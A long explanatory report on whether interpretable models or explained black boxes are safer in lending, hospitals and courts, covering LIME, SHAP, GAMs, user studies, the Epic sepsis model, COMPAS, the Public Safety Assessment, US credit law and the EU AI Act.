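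Heile and colleagues allowed at most a quarter of cases to go to the black box, which in their main tests was XGBoost. On Californian housing data, the combined model was 91.0% accurate, the same as XGBoost alone, compared with 88.9% for a single tree. On most of the 17 datasets they report in full, the combined model's accuracy was not significantly different from that of the best method. One exception was the Rl dataset, where the combined model was 79.7% accurate and XGBoost 82.8%. To get within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, they had to send about 40% of cases to the black box.

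People whose cases stay in the trees get a short, fixed set of conditions that fully determined the decision, which is better than anything TICL³ offers. The others know only that a black box decided. Their cases tend to be the hardest, and the black box's error rate on them can be more than ten times the trees' error rate on the rest. These people probably also have the most reason to question the decision. A lender could instead send their cases to a loan officer, or use an EBM as the last stage, which would keep every decision readable but lose some accuracy. The method works with any black box, so a foundation model could replace XGBoost, which might reduce the errors but wouldn't make the decisions easier to explain.

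## Is an interpretable model safer in use than an explained black box?

If a readable model is as accurate as a black box, that shows only that requiring a readable model does not reduce accuracy. People require one because they expect to find and fix errors that they would miss in a black box. If a post hoc explanation of a black box exposed the same errors, a lender could keep the most accurate black box. The evidence favours readable models when an expert inspects the model before anyone relies on it, but it is much weaker when a doctor or loan officer has a single case to decide.

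### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME explains a black box's prediction by varying the input and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a model gives a loan applicant an 85% risk of default. LIME generates perhaps a thousand hypothetical applicants who differ slightly from her, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting the applicants most similar to her most heavily. If those with more debt tend to get higher risks, debt gets a positive weight in the formula. The formula describes how the model behaves for applicants like her and may be wrong for others.

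SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. Say the model uses only debt and account age, and its average prediction is 40%. With one woman's debt and other people's account ages, it predicts 50% on average. With her account age and other people's debts, it predicts 45% on average, and with both of her own values it predicts 85%. Debt therefore adds 10 points if SHAP counts it first and 40 if second, so its share is the average, 25. Account age adds 5 or 35, so its share is 20. The two shares add up to 45 points, the difference between her prediction and the average.

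The total is exact, but the shares could still mislead her. She might expect ordinary debt to lower her risk by 25 points, to 60%. The model's estimate would be about 45%, because most of her risk comes from the combination of heavy debt and young accounts, and SHAP splits that joint effect evenly between the two.

### Objections to explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that no explanation can be completely faithful to a black box. If one were, people could use it instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. That conclusion goes a little too far, because a lender can run both on every applicant, see where they disagree, and distrust the explanation in those cases.

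Her other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an explanation can agree with the black box on nearly every case and still give the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to defendants' COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal record in the data, so a linear model might give weight to race only to compensate for nonlinear patterns it can't represent. She prefers to call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

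Different explanation methods also give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they ran into this in their daily work. If LIME attributes a loan rejection to the applicant's debt and SHAP attributes it to the age of her account, the lender has little evidence for choosing between them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training black boxes so that the methods agree more often. The lender could then give the applicant a single explanation, though it could still be wrong.

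The owner of a black box could also rig its explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered records, many of which look unlike any real person, and *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* cites researchers who exploited this weakness to attack explanations. A lender could in principle build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not on the altered records. It could not hide discrimination this way with a points table that it published and actually used.

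### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

The best quantitative reply to Rudin comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They reason that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, people should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For each input, they averaged the SHAP shares of many training cases into a curve, such as the typical share for each level of debt. Then they added up the curves without fitting them to the outcomes. They did the same with LIME. These were the average AUCs on new cases:

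| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Curves rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Curves rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think this result counts somewhat against Rudin's position, because the black boxes were more accurate than the GAM and the SHAP curves were nearly as informative about the outcomes as the GAM. They add that a score of this kind can't settle the dispute, which is also about auditing and people's ability to challenge decisions.

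But the rebuilt SHAP predictor is a sum of curves, so it is a GAM. Its score shows that SHAP can recover roughly what a readable model would have learned. The black boxes' remaining lead comes from combinations of inputs, which the curves can't show. A bank that deployed the black box and inspected its SHAP curves would be getting the extra accuracy from a part of the model that nobody had inspected. Across 13 datasets, the SHAP curves reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' own outputs, and the LIME curves 54%. Rescaling the LIME curves raised this to 76%, so LIME was often wrong about the size of an effect rather than its shape. The GAM in the comparison also had no two-input terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap while staying readable.

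The study also tested several standard scores for judging explanations. When the researchers shuffled an explanation's curves so that the effects no longer matched the right values, a score called infidelity rated the original higher only 35% of the time, less often than chance. Two scores that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs also usually rated damaged versions higher. Two others rated the original higher more than 95% of the time. A lender whose explanation methods disagree therefore needs to check the score it uses to choose between them.

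### Do people catch more mistakes?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. For each apartment, the different versions showed the same prediction, with one exception, so differences in behaviour came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

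People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although on average people would have done better to accept the model's price. The researchers also included apartments on which the model was badly wrong. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

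The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who got a warning that the apartment was unusual. A hospital could use either remedy with a black box too, by asking doctors for their own judgement first or by flagging unusual patients.

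These participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and they couldn't change the formula. A nurse who has used the same points table for years might do better. The researchers had time to study the formula, and by reading it they saw that it put too much value on extra bathrooms. They designed the trick apartments around that flaw, which many participants missed while they were busy pricing apartments.

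Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited people who worked in education or property, 168 for each of two tasks. In one task, the models predicted which students would fail, and in the other, which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one readable model and one black box, guessed what each would predict for a new case, and named its most important input. Overall, people did about equally well with both kinds, and they found the readable models more confusing. With decision trees, they often assumed the first question in the tree was the most important one, even when it wasn't.

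Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants thought the second question was about the individual case rather than the whole model. Everyone also saw a ranking of the most important inputs, so the black boxes weren't fully opaque. And even without knowing how a model works, a teacher can often guess that an accurate one will flag a struggling student. Participants didn't have to catch an error in either task, so the study provides less evidence about safety than the apartment experiments do.

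Later work is not much more encouraging. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-studies that did not find that explanations improved people's performance, and other research that found benefits when explanations suited the user and task. In the paper's own experiment, 108 people played managers of a bicycle-rental company. A program chose from 92 GAMs of similar accuracy and, for one group, adapted its choice to each person. People in that group ended up with different models, but they drew no better conclusions from them than the control group did. Both groups said they understood the models well.

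### Readable models that contradict each other

An inspector who reads a GAM learns what the model does, but may be wrong to assume that the world works the same way. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* compares GAMs that fit the Florida arrest records about equally well, with AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745. Race had almost no effect on the predicted risk of rearrest in a sparse version of the EBM, but a strong effect in a GAM made of smooth curves. The smooth model's predicted risk also rose steeply with length of stay, which had no effect in a third model.

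The sparse EBM repeatedly updates whichever curve reduces the error most, so it can pick up a racial pattern through columns correlated with race and leave the race curve flat. An auditor who checked only that curve would see no problem. The ordinary EBM updates the curve for every column in turn and showed a much larger effect of race. Neither model can show whether race itself changes anyone's behaviour or treatment.

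Sparse models can also do worse for small groups. If a column matters only to people with a rare disease, dropping it barely changes the overall error. On census records used to predict income, the sparse EBM's loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". On the Florida records, its loss was 0.5% higher overall, 6% higher for the 31 Asian defendants and 2% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. Those two groups are too small for their figures to be reliable, so the census result is better evidence. The same reasoning applies to any seven-line points table.

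This makes it hard for one model to serve every reader. An auditor looking for hidden bias is better off with a model that uses many inputs, but apartment buyers handled the eight-input formula worse than any other version. A hospital could give its auditors every curve and show doctors only the score, with a warning when a patient is unusual.

### Is testing enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for readable models is misplaced, especially in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have also trusted convincing explanations that were wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, a theory that clinical trials eventually refuted. On this view, a hospital should judge a model by how well it performs in a rigorous test of the task it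 will be used for. If it chooses a less accurate model because people can read it, some patients will get the wrong diagnosis. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the charge that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". The philosopher Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), challenges the wider assumption that there is an important black box problem to solve.

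The comparison with drugs shows how demanding the tests would have to be. Regulators approve a drug only after researchers have given it to people and tracked the results. Researchers usually test a predictive model on old records, and the pneumonia network that might have sent asthmatics home did well on those. A trial in which doctors acted on its advice could have exposed the danger, but only by putting asthmatics at risk. Researchers found the danger without that risk by reading a rule. But they recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because doctors could explain it. They might have accepted an equally dangerous rule about a less familiar condition, so a hospital that reads its model still needs to test it.

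The charge of lethal prejudice also assumes that the readable model is less accurate. If the two models are equally accurate, choosing the readable one causes no additional deaths. The charge is more serious if the newest black boxes turn out to be clearly better at diagnosis.

*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretable systems partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes. That preference may affect which systems get used, but it isn't evidence of safety. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-input black box, but they used it no better. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors working with AI more accurate. The two meta-studies suggest that hospitals should test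 for this benefit before relying on it.

Grote's more practical standard, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, is that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. Experiments so far provide little evidence that readable models help doctors make better decisions. The case that they help ensure a model works on new patients is stronger, because an inspector can look for patterns that depend on how one hospital treats people or keeps its records.

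### What an inspector can find and fix

In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, an EBM was trained on intensive-care records, and its curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. Staff usually don't take this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The model had in effect learned to treat 332 as a sign that a patient was too healthy to test, so it would have underestimated the risk of a sick patient whose true reading was 332. A GAM made of smooth curves had nearly the same AUC but couldn't show the drop.

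The EBM's predicted risk also dipped at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above those levels. This explanation needs some caution, because the EBM still produced a jump at 225 when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve. Anyone who finds a strange pattern has to check it against the records before changing the model.

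Once the inspector has confirmed a fault, a GAM is easy to edit. Flattening the drop at 332 changes only the scores of patients with that reading. With a black box, the hospital would have to repair the data, retrain the model and explain it again, and as Rudin points out, it would have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. But editing a curve isn't always a complete fix. If a hospital removed the effect of asthma, a column for asthma drugs might still carry the same pattern.

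Users of a readable model can also see what it leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. She also worries about typing errors in COMPAS's 130 or more inputs. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of these forms will contain a mistake, compared with 5% of forms with five entries. But this is an argument for using fewer inputs, and a black box with five inputs would have the same advantage.

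These cases, together with the electrical-grid records that Rudin's team repaired, show that people can audit readable models, edit them and use them to find bad data. They don't show how much better readable models are for this than explained black boxes. SHAP curves carry nearly as much information about outcomes as a GAM's curves do, so an analyst who plotted them might also have noticed the drop at 332. To measure the difference, researchers could plant the same faults in the data behind a GAM and a black box. One team of auditors would get the GAM and another the black box with SHAP, and the researchers would count how many faults each team found and fixed. It is still an assumption that a readable model also makes doctors and loan officers more alert to its mistakes, and the apartment experiments count against it.

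## Which models did lenders, hospitals and courts adopt?

Several of the best-known black boxes in lending, medicine and criminal justice are fairly simple formulas that their owners keep secret. Lenders increasingly use more complicated models, which predominate in medical imaging. Hospitals and courts still use published points tables every day. American and European law often entitles people to reasons for a decision, but it almost never requires the model behind the decision to be readable.

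### Lending

The classic FICO score, which most large American lenders consult, comes from a set of scorecards that add up points much as the seven-line table does. FICO publishes rough weights, such as 35% for payment history and 30% for amounts owed, but not the points. The score is therefore a black box mainly because FICO keeps the points secret, and COMPAS seems to be a black box for the same reason.

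Many lenders combine this score with their own model, for which boosted trees are an alternative to logistic regression. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, reported in *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) that machine learning had spread furthest in credit cards and unsecured personal loans.

Surveys of the whole industry give more recent figures. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 75% of firms said they already used AI, up from 58% in 2022. Foundation models accounted for 17% of the uses. These figures count chatbots and fraud alerts along with credit models, so they don't show how many British lenders decide loans with a black box. A third of the uses came from outside suppliers, and 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A model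 can be a black box to the firm using it even if its supplier can interpret it. The two regulators ran a new survey in 2026 and expected results by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

The lender chooses the model and loses money when a borrower defaults. When the lender refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant bears the harm. The lender rarely finds out about the mistake because it never made the loan, so it has less reason to look for faults that cause wrongful refusals than for faults that cause defaults.

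### Reasons for refusing credit

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the duty in its official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a main one.
- The lender must give the true reason even if the applicant can't see why it matters. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
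- The lender needn't say how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that she had lived there too briefly.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also suggests a way to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who were only just approved, and reports the factors on which she compares worst. The applicant from the first section scored 8 on a table where points count against her. Suppose people who were only just approved, with a score of 2, had the averages below.

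| Factor | Her points | Average for people just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk estimate | 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Revolving debt | 0 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| Recent credit inquiry | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Age of accounts | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

The lender would report the first four. Debt comes second even though it added nothing to her score, because most approved applicants had debt low enough to reduce theirs.

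A boosted model doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another way to work out how much each factor contributed to a refusal. SHAP is an obvious candidate because it compares an applicant's prediction with the average prediction, much like a method in the Regulation B commentary that compares the applicant with all applicants. But the reasons a lender gives must be accurate, and explanation methods often disagree. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), FinRegLab and Stanford researchers tested explanation tools from several companies alongside free ones. Some tools reliably identified the inputs behind a model's refusals, but none did best on every test. A lender that chooses its tool carefully can probably use a black box and still meet its duty to give accurate reasons.

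A points table is therefore a convenient way to meet the duty, but not a required one. The applicant also learns much less from the notice than she would from the table. If the notice lists "age of accounts", she still doesn't know how long to wait, or whether waiting would be enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who use complex algorithms still have to give specific reasons when they deny credit. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the agency's warning that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand." A second circular, issued in 2023, covered the proper use of the sample forms for giving those reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

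The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and the regulation. Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center argue that companies must still comply or risk private lawsuits, and that consumers' lawyers can still cite the old guidance for its reasoning. But borrowers have probably lost the regulator's promise to apply the duty to opaque models.

The agency then amended the regulation itself, effective 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists three main changes, none of them to the duty to give reasons. But one change, the end of the "effects test", may affect how closely lenders examine their models. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a policy that was neutral on its face but put a protected group at a disadvantage. Without it, lenders have less reason to check whether a seemingly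 neutral variable is a proxy for race.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, wrote that the CFPB had issued a new Circular 2026-03 in May, restating that using a black-box model doesn't excuse lenders from adverse action notice requirements. The number and contents he gives are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that he may have confused the two.

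Some states are adding their own rules. Colorado's now cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Human review lets a borrower dispute a decision with a person, but that person may not understand the model any better than the borrower does.

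### Hospitals

Rudin notes that doctors have devised hundreds of points-based scores and use them throughout medicine. British hospitals use one called NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians published in 2017, to spot patients who are getting worse. A nurse gives up to three points for each of six observations, such as pulse and temperature, and adds two if the patient is on oxygen. A total of five or more calls for an urgent review. The scoring table is public, and a nurse can see at once which observation raised the score.

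Many American hospitals instead use predictors that come with their records software. Epic, the largest supplier of that software, offered one for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any large outside test appeared. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

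Epic's model was a logistic regression, so complexity wasn't the problem. Epic answered its critics by saying that administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula. If so, the model was a black box to outside researchers and to most of the doctors who got the alerts, but not to every buyer. Even so, access to the formula does a hospital little good unless someone with the time and knowledge examines it.

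A reader might have noticed that the model's inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) measured how much the model depended on such clues. Its AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. So before doctors suspected an infection, the model did hardly better than guessing. As with the asthma patients, it had learned from what doctors did, and this was hard to see from a high AUC on old records.

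Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence that the model will work at another.

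Published scores have had mixed results against commercial ones. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson et al., 2024) compared six scores on more than 360,000 hospital stays. NEWS2 had an AUC of 0.831 for predicting that a patient would soon deteriorate, ahead of Epic's Deterioration Index at 0.808. But eCART, which uses boosted trees, reached 0.895. Some of the researchers had developed eCART, which calls for caution, but 0.06 is a large gap on a sample of that size. The study isn't a fair test of the parity claim, because a panel of experts chose NEWS2's points so that nurses could add them up, and the study didn't include a GAM fitted to eCART's inputs. Still, it suggests that hospitals that rely on a hand-made score could be giving up useful accuracy.

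Deep learning in medicine is mostly used for imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by mid-2025, about three quarters of them in radiology. The list doesn't record what kind of model each device uses, but the share using deep learning is probably high because modern image analysis relies on deep networks. The claim that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes doesn't extend to image data, so these devices are not evidence that hospitals passed over equally accurate interpretable models.

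Hospital managers usually choose the predictive model, often from those their records supplier offers. Nurses and doctors deal with the false alarms, and patients suffer when the model misses something. American law has required disclosure to the buyer rather than an explanation for the patient. A federal rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified records software to show customers how they had developed and tested their predictive models. At the end of that year, the health department proposed dropping much of this requirement.

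### Courts

Courts and prison systems in Florida, New York, Wisconsin and California have used COMPAS, a product of Equivant (formerly Northpointe). Public officials choose it, but its errors harm defendants, and some of those errors start with a wrong entry on the form. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation, was refused parole in 2016 after a poor COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer on his form but couldn't show how much it had raised his score, because the company kept the weights secret. With a points table, he could have worked this out quickly. Rudin points out that a mistake like this can keep someone in prison for years longer without any loss to the company that built the score.

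The law did little to encourage interpretable models. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that a Wisconsin judge had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS, whose workings were secret, in sentencing him. The state's supreme court disagreed and allowed judges to consider the score as long as they received written warnings about its limits and didn't treat it as decisive. The ruling didn't require a readable model or an explanation of the score.

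Other courts took a readable route. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a charity, paid for the Public Safety Assessment, which researchers built from about 750,000 past cases to help judges decide whom to release before trial. It uses nine facts from a defendant's age and criminal record, needs no interview and costs nothing to license. Kentucky began using it in 2013 and New Jersey in 2017, both across the whole state, and many counties elsewhere have adopted it. It produces separate scores for missing court and for a new arrest, plus a flag for violence. These are the points for missing court:

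| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 |
| Any missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A man with a pending charge, an old conviction and one missed court date last year gets four points, which a second table converts to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. If his lawyer shows that he was in hospital that day, everyone can see that his total should be two.

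The tool's rules can be read, but they only produce a score. Local officials decide which scores should lead to release, supervision or a recommendation to detain, so two counties can treat the same score of 4 differently. The public is also more likely to notice when the tool underestimates risk than when it overestimates it. A released defendant who commits a violent crime may make the news, while a man who sat in jail for weeks but would have come back to court probably won't.

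The assessment competes with COMPAS only for decisions before trial, since COMPAS also covers sentencing and parole. Its spread there is good evidence that courts will adopt a readable model when someone else has paid to build it. Readable tools can still face wider objections. California passed a law to replace cash bail with decisions based on risk assessment, but voters rejected it in 2020 before it took effect.

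### The European right to an explanation

European law covers all three fields, though unevenly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The right has exceptions, for instance when a contract requires such a decision or the person consents. Rudin objects that the regulation requires at most an explanation, not a readable model, and doesn't make clear whether the explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. Lawyers have also disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation at all. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, contrasts this ambiguity with the explicit right in the newer AI Act.

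In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, showing which personal data had been used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, though an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be.

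A points table makes such an answer easy, but a lender can also get one from a black box by searching for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The lender might then report that the loan would have been approved with $1,000 less debt. Rudin doubts that such answers are enough, partly because the smallest change differs from person to person. The software can't determine whether a particular applicant would find it easier to pay off $1,000 or to wait six months.

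Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Under the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person who considers a decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A bank could comply by describing what the score contributed and which facts mattered most, without disclosing the model. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' organisation, insists that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

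The right in Article 86 covers systems listed in one annex of the Act, including those used for credit scoring and law enforcement. Medical devices are mostly classed as high-risk under a different annex, so many patients diagnosed by an AI device will have no claim under Article 86. Article 13 comes closest to requiring readable models. Providers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but they don't have to use a model that people can follow from input to prediction.

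Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Cooley, amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in credit, employment and law enforcement by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

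Under the amended Article 113, the Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026, and the amendments didn't postpone Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the section that defines which systems are high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A refused borrower who invoked the right today could expect the bank to reply that no system yet counts as high-risk.

### Rudin's two mandates

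Rudin proposed two rules that would go further than any of these. The first would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performed equally well. Sellers would have to check for such a model before selling a black box, and she suggests that marketing a black box when one exists might count as false advertising. Developers could no longer charge for each use of a model that anyone can copy, so she proposes paying them a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. A foundation paid for the Public Safety Assessment in roughly this way.

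She concedes that the rule could drive companies away from useful work if it applied too broadly. It would also need to define "equally well", because a seller could always claim an advantage too small for a hospital to check, and to specify how hard a seller must look for an interpretable alternative. The rule would most affect products like COMPAS, which a three-rule list matched in Florida. It would have less effect on a bank whose new foundation model beat an EBM by 0.02 in AUC on the bank's own loans.

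The second proposal is less strict. An organisation that introduced a black box would have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. Buyers and regulators could then decide whether the difference was worth the loss of readability, and no one would need to define when two models are equally accurate. An organisation could evade the rule by reporting a badly built readable model, such as a single CART tree trained on raw columns. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage this, but a regulator could do more by naming the methods to try and requiring the same prepared data for both models. The second proposal has also remained more useful, because it would still show the size of the gap when black boxes are more accurate, whereas the first rule would no longer apply.

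No jurisdiction appears to have adopted either mandate. Idaho has come closest to the first, with a 2019 law on the tools its courts use before trial. Developers must open the data and records behind these tools to public inspection and can't claim trade secrecy against a defendant who wants to see how his score was calculated. The law doesn't limit complexity, so a published neural network would comply. The federal rule on records software resembled the second mandate because it required suppliers to disclose how well their models performed, but it never required them to report how well an interpretable model would have performed.

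## Why did deep learning win adoption anyway?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, became popular because it was far more accurate than older methods on photographs, speech and text. Its early results on tabular data were mixed, and for years the usual black-box model for such data was a set of boosted trees. Researchers and companies tried deep networks on tables anyway, mostly for convenience, money and expected future gains, and the networks gained a clear lead in accuracy there later.

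### Photographs before tables

The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each new photograph, and it failed if none was right. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network that failed on 15.3% of the photographs. The next-best entry failed on 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

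Most of the other teams wrote programs to pick out edges and textures, then trained a simpler model on the results. The Toronto network started from the pixels and learned which features to detect. A points table can't work from pixels, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning to assign points to. Individual words have meanings, but those meanings depend heavily on the surrounding words.

So deep learning won adoption for images because it was more accurate. The parity claim doesn't cover images, but this success probably affected which models people used on tabular data. Google bought the three researchers' small company within months. Companies that had hired deep-learning engineers and bought chips to train networks then had good reason to try the networks on other data.

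### Feeding in the whole hospital record

In 2018 Google researchers and colleagues at three universities tried deep learning on hospital records. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Electronic Health Records* says that useful predictions must be both accurate and "scalable", meaning easy to produce for any important outcome at any hospital. Older methods were not scalable because someone had to choose and clean the variables for each new prediction, which can take 80% of the work. Earlier models used a median of only 27 variables, according to a review that Tangchitnob (2023) cites in *Journal Club*, a set of slides about the Google study.

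The Google team skipped the choosing. They turned each patient's whole record, including drug orders, test results and the words in doctors' notes, into one long list in order of time. The data covered 216,221 hospital stays at two hospitals and came to nearly 47 billion entries. Three kinds of neural network read the lists, and the team averaged their predictions. These were the AUCs at the two hospitals:

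| Outcome | Neural networks | Logistic regression on chosen columns |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, predicted after 24 hours | 0.95 and 0.93 | 0.85 and 0.86 |
| Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.75 and 0.76 | 0.70 and 0.68 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.86 and 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.74 |

These gaps are large enough to affect doctors' workload. At the first hospital, doctors following the networks' warnings would have had to check 7.4 patients for each one who died, compared with 14.3 if they had followed the logistic regression's.

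But the logistic regression had far less information than the networks. To predict deaths, it used little more than four vital signs and 24 common laboratory tests. The study's supplement has a fairer comparison, in which logistic regression also used all the available variables. According to Tangchitnob, one version ignored when events happened, and another grouped them into five periods, from the past day to more than a year ago. *Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) reports that logistic regression with the full record came "very close to or within the margin of error" of the networks on all three outcomes. Most of the networks' advantage in the table therefore seems to have come from using the whole record.

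This also weakens the idea that deep learning won by saving labour. Converting records automatically saved the team a great deal of work, but logistic regression could use the converted records too, and its only extra step was choosing the five periods. Meanwhile, the team used more than 201,000 hours of processor time, or about 23 years on a single chip, to find good settings for the networks.

The supplement supports the case for readable models less than it first appears to. A logistic regression with tens of thousands of inputs is simple in form, but no doctor could read it. The version with a few dozen inputs scored 0.85. A GAM or a well-built points table might have done much better with a few dozen carefully prepared columns, but the study didn't include one.

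If the main attraction of deep learning was saving labour, it could have won adoption without being more accurate. A hospital without analysts might sensibly accept a network that was no more accurate than an interpretable model, or even slightly less. It might not realise that it had lost the chance to catch errors while preparing the data columns.

### Mixed results on other records

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic were less impressed by deep learning. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning and alternative learning strategies for retrospective real-world clinical data*, compared it with older methods in five of the clinic's projects. They gave the older methods simple summaries of each changing measurement, such as its highest, lowest and average values. These were the AUCs of the best network and its rivals:

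| Prediction | Best neural network | Best older method | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding after bowel surgery | 0.805 | 0.822 (boosted trees) | 0.735 |
| Course of childhood asthma | 0.845 | 0.947 (random forest) | 0.875 |
| Time to first leukaemia treatment | 0.805 | 0.924 (random forest) | 0.795 |
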